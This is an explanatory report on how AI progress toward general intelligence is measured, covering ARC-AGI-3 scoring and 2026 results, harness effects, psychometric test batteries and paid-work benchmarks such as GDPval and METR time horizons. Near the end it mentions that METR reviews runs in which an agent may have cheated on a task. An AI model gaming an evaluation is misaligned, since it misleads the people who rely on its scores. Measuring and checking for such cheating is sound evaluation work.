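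ARC Prize set the human standard by testing members of the public in San Francisco, 486 according to the technical report and 458 according to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published with the data. Participants had one attempt at each game they played. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is easy to misread, because a typical person cannot solve them all. In the published data for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten players of one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen players of another did. Some players who did not finish may have given up before reaching the limit of their ability, since half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes,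 although players had about twenty.

### How the scoring works

The score for a level depends on how many moves a system needs compared with the median for people who completed it. Suppose five people complete a level in 12, 16, 20, 30 and 45 moves, so the median is 20. A system that takes 25 moves has an efficiency of 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. ARC Prize squares this to get 0.64, so the system scores 64 per cent. If it took 40 moves, it would score 25 per cent. The squaring heavily penalises a system that wins by trying almost everything. Testers normally stop a system once it has used five times the human median, by which point it could earn at most 4 per cent.

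Later levels count more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. A score of 64 per cent on the last level therefore adds 0.64 × 6/21, or about 18 percentage points, to the game's score. A system can earn up to 115 per cent on a level, so very efficient play on one level can make up for slightly slow play on another. But a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of the levels completed, so a system that completes only the first five of six levels can score at most 15/21, or about 71 per cent.

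ARC Prize originally compared systems with the second-best player on each level. In the example above, that player took 16 moves, so a system that took 25 would have scored (16 ÷ 25)², or about 41 per cent. ARC Prize switched to the median player because the old standard depended too much on luck. In at least one level, players had to make a choice without enough information, and that choice could put the shortest solution out of reach. ARC Prize also raised the cap on a level's score from 100 to 115 per cent. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

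The median covers only people who completed the level, so a score of 100 per cent means finishing every game about as efficiently as a typical person who succeeded. The average tester would score far lower, because most attempts at the public games ended before the last level.

### Results in 2026

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.5 per cent. Two newer models that spring, which ARC Prize studied in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, also scored below 1 per cent. On 9 July ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 per cent. Two weeks later Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2 per cent. It also beat five public games that no earlier model had finished, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

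GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It scored 62.7 per cent when ARC Prize used its own minimal harness, called Standard, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its models. Faisal reports Standard scores for three newer models from the results that ARC Prize announced on 4 December, and ARC Prize lists a best score for each:

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
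|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The Astra models and Gemini got their best scores with the Provider Adapter, and Claude presumably did too. Another version of Gemini 4, called Carbon, reached 99.1 per cent. The newest models' best scores are nearly tied, with GPT-6.2 Astra slightly ahead, but Claude leads when they all use the Standard harness, and their scores are then more than 30 points apart.

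Much smaller systems also did well in the Kaggle contest for ARC-AGI-3, which Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent. Frieder scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard, using a single graphics processor for nine hours. The agents tested their guesses about a game with short bursts of moves. They kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts, which they could read when earlier turns were no longer in the model's memory. The system did no further training on the test games, so it learned each one only through these notes and its recent history.

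ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra tracked each game in its own compact notation, recording details such as its position and the order in which to move parts of a mechanism. In a separate test, it could also run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes that result to the model and its tools together.

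Leading models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) found a similar pattern in a specially built agent. In one run, the agent cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games and matched or beat the human standard on two thirds of those it cleared. These results suggest that discovering the rules is the hard part for these systems, and that efficient play follows fairly easily.

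Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. Human testers were paid about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. If they finished 42 per cent of the games they tried, as they did with the public ones, each completed game would cost about $35. People therefore cost roughly a tenth as much as Astra, though the gap may be smaller because the hidden games are harder. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a person's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. That figure is less useful because the price of using Astra covers much more than electricity.

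### Why the harness changes the score

A model has access to earlier turns only if its harness or its provider's software sends them back. The Standard harness sends back the model's inputs and visible replies, but not its hidden reasoning. It instructs the model to include in its reply any information it will need later. When the history gets too long, the harness drops the oldest turns. The Provider Adapter also preserves the hidden reasoning, and when the history gets too long, it replaces old turns with a summary (compaction).

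Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested when forgetting does the most harm. In 200 artificial episodes, a small OpenAI model saw a fact early and much later had to use it to choose one of ten options. The model was right every time when it had its full history, and also when the harness kept only recent turns but let it look the fact up again. With only recent turns and no way to look the fact up, it was right in 15 of the 200 episodes, slightly worse than chance.

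An agent may be unable to look up a rule it discovered earlier in a game. For example, it might work out on the second level that touching a blue block reverses its controls, and need this rule on the fifth. If the harness has dropped the early turns and the agent didn't record the rule in its notes, it has to discover the rule again, which takes extra moves and lowers its score.

Lencevicius then changed the Standard harness step by step toward the Provider Adapter, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games:

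| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 9.2 |
| Old turns summarised instead of dropped | 63.1 |
| Old turns summarised, with no instruction to take notes | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns recovered 86 per cent of the gap without restoring any hidden reasoning, and it raised the score on all four games. Lencevicius stresses that the effect sizes are very uncertain. The study used games on which the Provider Adapter was already known to help a lot, and counted only one run of each setup per game. Two Standard runs of the same game scored 58 and 18, so chance alone can make a large difference.

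Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that hidden reasoning matters. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off and 17.5 per cent with a little reasoning, possibly because without hidden reasoning it had to think in its visible replies, which the harness kept. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of effort.

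Perception may be an obstacle as well as memory. People see a game as a picture, whereas a model may receive each frame as a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception limits the scores more than planning does. The paper's agent scored 63.5 per cent with a briefing and a map and 59.4 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. ARC Prize had argued at launch that perception was not the limiting factor. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers at Duke University had built, although the frames came in the same format both times.

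### Whether memory is part of the system

One view is that the model and its memory features form a single system. Customers can use both, so a test without the memory understates what the product can do. Burnell and colleagues likewise advise testing the whole system. The comparison with people also supports this view, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a few moves earlier. A model in the Standard harness cannot, and has only a written record that keeps losing its oldest entries.

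The other view is that each company's memory features make it harder to compare models. Outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning that the features preserve, so they can't easily tell how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the software around it. The Standard harness treats every model alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to win using this harness, deciding for itself what to write down.

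The two sides argued about this in July, after OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat Claude Opus 5 if testers kept its reasoning and used compaction. Chollet's reply, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both harnesses.

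Chollet's distinction is a good one. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on one game with the Duke harness but still scored zero on another, so the harness's builders had probably supplied strategies that suited only some games. A feature that only keeps a model's earlier reasoning contains no such hints. A system's Provider Adapter score is therefore a better measure of whether it can learn an unfamiliar game.

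The Standard score is more useful for comparing models, partly because models still have room to improve on it. But it measures note-taking as well as learning. Claude Fable 5.2 may lead because it is better at working out the games or at recording what it has worked out.

### What a near-perfect score means

Astra's result is strong evidence that a general-purpose model can work out the rules and goals of dozens of games it has not seen. Astra could not have memorised the solutions unless the hidden games had leaked, and random search would have taken far too many moves. In March, the best models had almost no success with such games.

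The score does not show how much practice a system had before the test. Chollet's formal definition counts earlier experience against a system, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game being played. If a model trained on a million computer-generated games played as well as one that had never seen a game, both would get the same score. Such training is a serious possibility, because ARC Prize thinks that developers' models practiced this way on the grid puzzles. People also have experience of games and puzzles, but far less. Making the hidden games different from the public ones reduces the value of such practice but can't remove it.

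The score also doesn't count how much a model thinks between moves. The game doesn't advance until the model presses a key, so the model can first reason at length or use its built-in tools. Leaving out this thinking makes sense if the aim is to measure how much a system learns from each experience, but it makes the score a poor guide to work where delay is harmful, such as driving or emergency medicine.

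ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not call the model AGI, partly because the games have a narrow format. The games are also deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and one careful experiment can establish a rule. A shopkeeper who sells more after cutting a price cannot be as sure of the reason, because the weather or a competitor closing might explain the increase. Each level also has a fixed goal and ends when the player reaches it, whereas a manager may have to decide what is worth achieving and may not know for years whether the choice was right.

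Those are good reasons for caution, although they could also look like changing the standard whenever AI meets it. ARC Prize openly describes the gap between current AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" in its technical report, and it plans new versions as AI improves. The drawback is that no score on any one version can show that AGI has arrived. Better evidence would be if test designers repeatedly failed to find anything that ordinary people can readily learn and AI cannot.

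ARC Prize is working on another version, ARC-AGI-4. Faisal reports that it should appear in early 2027 and will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. ARC Prize is also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself.

Invention will be harder to test than learning a game. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 knew how to win every level, but a test of invention has to credit good ideas that its designers did not think of. A fair human standard will also be harder to find, since ten members of the public might invent very little in a 90-minute session. The designers could score a solution by how well it works, without judging whether it is new, but then a system could do well by finding an old idea that fits.

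## Test batteries modelled on human psychology

Learning unfamiliar games is only one mental ability. Someone who excelled at it but forgot everything overnight could not keep most jobs. Psychologists test people with batteries, which are sets of short tests that each target a different ability. Several research groups want to judge AI in the same way, and they treat human-level intelligence as reaching a human standard on every ability in a list.

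### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", which rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. In the definitions that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target standard.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes levels of AI performance. The first level is "emerging". A "competent" system performs at least as well as half of skilled adults, "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo is a virtuoso system, but a narrow one. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist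 AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) notes that these tasks include learning new skills. The systems of around 2024 were only "emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones points out that most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to the competent level.

That level is harder to reach than it sounds, because each task is judged against a different group of skilled adults. A typical accountant is at the 50th percentile of accountants but would do badly against translators at translation. No one is competent in this sense at most tasks.

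Morris and colleagues treated autonomy as a third matter, with its own scale from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone.

The scheme gives five grades of performance above "no AI" but only two of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels of generality as well. A more practical difficulty is that Morris and colleagues refer to "most tasks" without supplying the list of tasks this requires.

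### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a list of abilities to test. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth respectively.

Their list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which they describe as the best-supported model of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving many tests to large groups of people and finding which scores rise and fall together. People with a large vocabulary usually know a lot of general facts, but they are less reliably good at rotating shapes in their heads. That pattern suggests that vocabulary and general knowledge tests draw on a shared ability, and shape rotation tests on a different one. The statistical method, factor analysis, produces three layers. The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow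 abilities, which group into broad ones such as reasoning and visual processing. The top layer is a single general factor, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do fairly well on the others.

One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of them, including smell, touch and physical coordination, and formed ten domains from the rest. They left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. Each domain is worth 10 per cent of the total:

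| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
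| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft novel read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

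Both models' biggest gap is in storing new memories, where they scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the model has to learn the context again in every interaction. Developers work around it by putting a lot of material, such as all the code for a program, into the text the model reads before it answers. This is expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it fails for work that builds up context over weeks. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness.

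GPT-5's 57 per cent is a total across the domains, not the share of people it outperformed. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing measures of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance. The domains describe kinds of task rather than a fixed exam, and anyone can assess them with whatever tests are available, so two graders could reach different totals.

Most well-educated adults would not score 100 per cent on the battery. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and few graduates could answer all three. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that full marks represent somebody who has mastered everything in the battery, which is a higher standard than having a degree.

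The equally weighted categories are divided into skills with different weights. Inferring a rule from examples is worth four points, but planning is worth only one, the same as judging simple patterns in music. A system that could not plan at all might therefore score 99 per cent.

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so their figures describe the technology of 2025. Newer models would probably score higher on reasoning, because that domain includes ARC-style puzzles and the best models now solve nearly all of them. Progress in mathematics can no longer raise the total, because GPT-5 already had full marks.

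Memory is harder to predict. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to improve on memory when running as an agent, but doubted it would get full marks in every domain. The consultancy Forrester says in a blog post, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, that what GPT-6 Astra learns in a game "dies with the run".

A product that saves notes between conversations could pass many of the memory tasks, such as recalling yesterday's grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably call that another contortion, but their tasks as written test only whether the system remembers.

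### A profile in place of a total

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still have no lasting memory, and they recommend reporting the separate results alongside the total. Burnell and colleagues base their 2026 framework on separate results of this kind, which they call a cognitive profile.

They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
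- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

Problem solving and social cognition each combine several of the other abilities on the list. Speed is not on the list, because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it separately.

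Testers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty, of varied format and difficulty. They would use held-out tests, whose items stay secret so that the system cannot have seen them in training. An independent body would check the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Finally, the testers would estimate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, with a margin of uncertainty.

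A score below the human median on any of the ten faculties would indicate a significant weakness. A system that scored above the median on all of them would probably do well in many real settings. If a system reached the 99th percentile on every faculty, Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample of people contains the full range of human ability.

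### Which people to compare with

Todd objects that beating randomly chosen people "isn't very interesting", because employers mostly hire specialists. In a country with one doctor for every 250 adults, for example, a system could know more medicine than 99 per cent of adults and still know less than every doctor. A representative sample is a much better standard for abilities that everyone uses, such as remembering a conversation or noticing that someone is upset.

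The best human's performance is another standard, but it is difficult to measure. If 1,000 people take a test, the top score depends on whether one exceptional person happened to be among them. Burnell and colleagues suggest using the 99th percentile partly because a single result affects it much less.

The same system could pass when compared with the median adult, fail when compared with the median professional, and score far below the best professional.

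### Turning a profile into a verdict

Anyone who wants a yes or no answer has to combine the ten results somehow. Suppose one system is at the 90th percentile on nine faculties and the 5th on memory, while another is at the 70th on all ten. Four common rules give these scores:

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 81.5 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 67.4 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean | 33.3 | 70 |
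| Minimum | 5 | 70 |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, so the uneven system gets 10 ÷ (9/90 + 1/5), or 33.3. If the pass mark is 75, the uneven system passes only on the arithmetic mean, and the even system fails on every rule. If the pass mark is 60, the even system passes on every rule, and the uneven system passes only on the arithmetic and geometric means.

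Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the mean lets strengths make up for severe weaknesses. All four rules belong to one family:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the separate scores, and *p* controls how much a high score can offset a low one. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches −∞. Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent, its total in an earlier version of the Hendrycks paper, to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 per cent.

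The new figures depend heavily on how the formula treats a zero. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory should make its result exactly zero. Fourati reports 16 per cent because the calculation replaces that zero with a millionth of a perfect score. Using a billionth instead would give about 8 per cent from the same test scores.

Fourati also finds it encouraging that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10 to 18 per cent depending on the version. This is weak support, because a model with no lasting memory could now get nearly full marks on those puzzles but would still score low on Fourati's measure.

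The weights in a test battery affect the total score as much as the formula does. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but gives half the total to sensing and movement, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50 per cent.

Another problem with averaging percentiles is that equal gaps between percentiles don't represent equal differences in ability. On an IQ scale, the 50th and 60th percentiles are about 4 points apart, while the 89th and 99th are about 16 points apart. Psychologists usually convert percentiles to a more even scale before combining them.

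Using the minimum score avoids hiding a weakness, but it can be very harsh. Most people would fail a test that required them to score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. Even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly strong, only about one in eleven would.

The size of the weakness also matters. Few people would deny that an adult with memory at the 5th percentile has general intelligence, but a system that cannot store anything new has a far more severe weakness. A sensible rule would therefore set a minimum memory score that most people would meet but a system with no lasting memory would not.

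*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes setting a separate pass mark for each family of abilities and scoring the family by the set of tests on which the system does worst. Somebody still has to choose the pass marks, but readers can see and dispute them, whereas an average hides the choice.

### Profiles of real systems

Burnell and colleagues' three profiles are hypothetical. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) reports measured ones, though for fewer abilities. The researchers first gave six models, most of them from 2024, an adapted version of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test. Clinical psychologists scored the answers against results from people. The researchers left out the parts that require hand movements, so they could not score processing speed.

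The models mostly scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which includes completing patterns and finding what is missing from a picture, five of the six scored below the 1st percentile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best profile, at the 99.9th percentile for verbal comprehension and the 10th for perceptual reasoning.

Many of these scores were at the top or bottom of the human scale, where the test can no longer measure improvement. The researchers therefore wrote a harder test with 428 questions, including sequences of up to 1,600 items to remember, compared with at most nine in the original. They gave it to six Gemini models and six OpenAI models, the latest being Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The odds of a correct answer were more than 50 times as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Gemini 1.5 Flash, enough to raise a 50 per cent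 chance to 98 per cent. The new test compares models with one another, so it does not show how they compare with people.

The battery's most informative part is a set of 39 algebra puzzles about balanced scales. The models received each puzzle once as text and once as pictures, with the same mathematical framework in both versions. They came close to mastering the text version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. They also made little progress at spotting what was missing from an image.

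Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from a limit in how the models are built, but they accept that too little visual training material could also explain it. Their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but they do show that a single score for "reasoning" would depend on the mix of words and pictures in the test.

Good tests are scarce for some of the other faculties. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. One winner, zxsimon, describes the work in the blog post *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one game, the player can gather resources or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes halfway through. After spending five days on a farm that could no longer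 be ready in time, Claude Haiku, a small model, wrote that this was "a critical mistake" but kept building.

That is a recognisable failure of executive function. But the human comparison for the games consisted of five people, far from a large representative sample. Inventing a good test takes much less work than measuring how the adult population does on it.

### Whether the tests work on machines

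Psychologists use results from people to choose and score the questions in an IQ test. *Position* (2025) argues that the scores may lose their meaning outside that population, and that reading them as strong evidence of human-like traits in AI is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing the test measures. The assumption that a test works the same way in two groups is called measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that psychologists examine this assumption carefully even when they take a test from one group of people to another.

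In a working memory test, the same perfect score can reflect different abilities in a person and a language model. A person who hears a string of digits has to hold them in mind to repeat them backwards, while a language model still has the digits in its input. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found that 2024 models scored at the top of the human range for working memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave the newer GPT-5 only 4 points out of 10. GPT-5 got full marks for text but lost points on sounds, images and combinations of the two.

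Vocabulary provides more direct evidence. People generally find rare words harder than common ones, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues designed their vocabulary test to get harder by using rarer words. The models performed about equally well on all the words.

Burnell and colleagues hold that AGI is about what a system can do, so it doesn't matter whether the system works as a person would. This defends the tests as measures of the tasks they contain, but not as evidence of what a system can do elsewhere. Psychologists use tasks such as repeating digits backwards, which have little use in themselves, because they can learn from the results about the rest of a person's life. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) calls this ecological validity, meaning that a result carries over to real-world settings.

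Decades of research link people's test results to their professional success, zxsimon observes, but little such research exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that someone still needs to do it. Researchers could give the same battery to a few dozen systems, assign them all real jobs, and check whether, for example, a low planning score predicts failure on long projects.

### Whether human faculties are the right parts

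*AI Evaluation* defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well across a range of information-processing tasks. Nobody can observe it directly, so psychologists infer it from test scores that vary together across people. Machines' scores may vary together in other ways. For example, a model with more training may improve at almost everything at once, which would make its abilities look like a single ability.

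Experts who start from human psychology still divide the mind differently. Burnell and colleagues count social cognition as one of ten faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues give it no domain of its own and assign 2 points out of 100 to understanding what other people believe. Burnell and colleagues expect that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines, and that machines will develop abilities that fit none of their categories. Language models already take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it.

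This objection weakens a passing result more than a failing one. If a system cannot learn a new procedure or follow a conversation between three people, it does not match human generality, however its own abilities divide up. But a system that passes every test may still lack an ability that nobody thought to include. Todd similarly guesses that even a score of 100 per cent on the Hendrycks domains would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

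Tools make it harder to tell which ability a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the system can search the internet, the test measures its search ability instead. Giving people the same tools as the system still leaves open which tools to allow. A reader commenting on Todd's essay pointed out that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and even more so with mathematical software. The time limit also affects how well people perform.

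Testing each faculty with and without tools would help developers locate a system's weaknesses. For example, its memory score might collapse when testers take away its saved notes.

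## Trials of AI on paid work

In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress in AI by the share of paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. He called this the "employment test" and wanted it to replace Turing's imitation game. It is based on the question employers usually ask, which is whether an applicant can do the work, rather than whether the applicant is above the median on ten mental faculties. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper.

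The employment test requires machines to do whole jobs. A receptionist greets visitors but also deals with jammed doors and parcels for people who have left, so a machine that only greets visitors does just part of the job. Nobody has run the full test, which would mean placing machines in a great many workplaces. Researchers instead try AI on individual tasks taken from jobs.

They also leave out most physical work. In 2007 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not been in before. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes a "coffee test" based on his remark. The robot has to find the kitchen, recognise a coffee machine it has never seen and work out where the household keeps the coffee. Most adults can do this, but nearly all the trials below do not test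 it, so an AI could get full marks on every one and still be no help with physical work such as roofing.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, all done mostly on a computer, in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied their own finished versions. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the AI's version with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

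At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 38.8 per cent. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, produced very different results. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and game development. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects (six of the 240), and GPT-5 on 1.7 per cent.

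A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) contrasts that 1.7 per cent with the 57 per cent GPT-5 scored on the Hendrycks battery of mental abilities. The contrast between the Index and GDPval is harder to explain, because both use professional work. According to the same comment, 45.6 per cent of the failures on the Index fell below a professional standard, and another 35.7 per cent were incomplete or malformed.

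All these figures are about a year old or more. They are more useful for comparing the two methods than for judging today's models.

### Three newer tests of computer work

AutomationBench, Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld 2.0 have newer results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model in September 2026, gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
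|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |

OpenAI compares Astra only with other models here, so the scores show that it outperformed them but not how close it came to human performance.

The original OSWorld, from 2024, gave agents 369 tasks in ordinary software such as spreadsheets and email. Agents saw the screen and used the mouse and keyboard, and a program then checked whether the resulting files and settings were correct. People completed about 72 per cent of the tasks. Astra's score of 72.6 per cent is for the part of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access, and it includes credit for partly completed tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the human score. OpenAI estimated that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75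 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers also disagree about which occupations to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that for many tasks the best models already cost more than they are worth. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect powerful AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra came top, despite doing badly at software engineering.

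Choosing tasks this way is a bad way to measure generality because it excludes the fields where AI is least useful, though it is sensible for an investor who wants to know where AI will make money.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long a task can get before an AI is likely to fail at it, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which is roughly as follows.

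1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as a 4-hour task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent tries each task six times, usually under the same conditions as the people. The tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, and METR's staff review runs in which the agent may have cheated.
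3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the fit uses the logarithm of that time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80 per cent.

The curve can be written as:

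chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In February 2026 METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50 per cent and 63 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two readings are enough to fix the curve, with *b* at about 0.53:

| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
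|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 63 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% |
| 29 hours | 41% |

The curve is so shallow that accepting failure on half of tasks instead of a fifth makes the horizon fourteen times as long. The same formula would put the 99% horizon at about nine seconds, but that number comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one properly would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

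A 14.5-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

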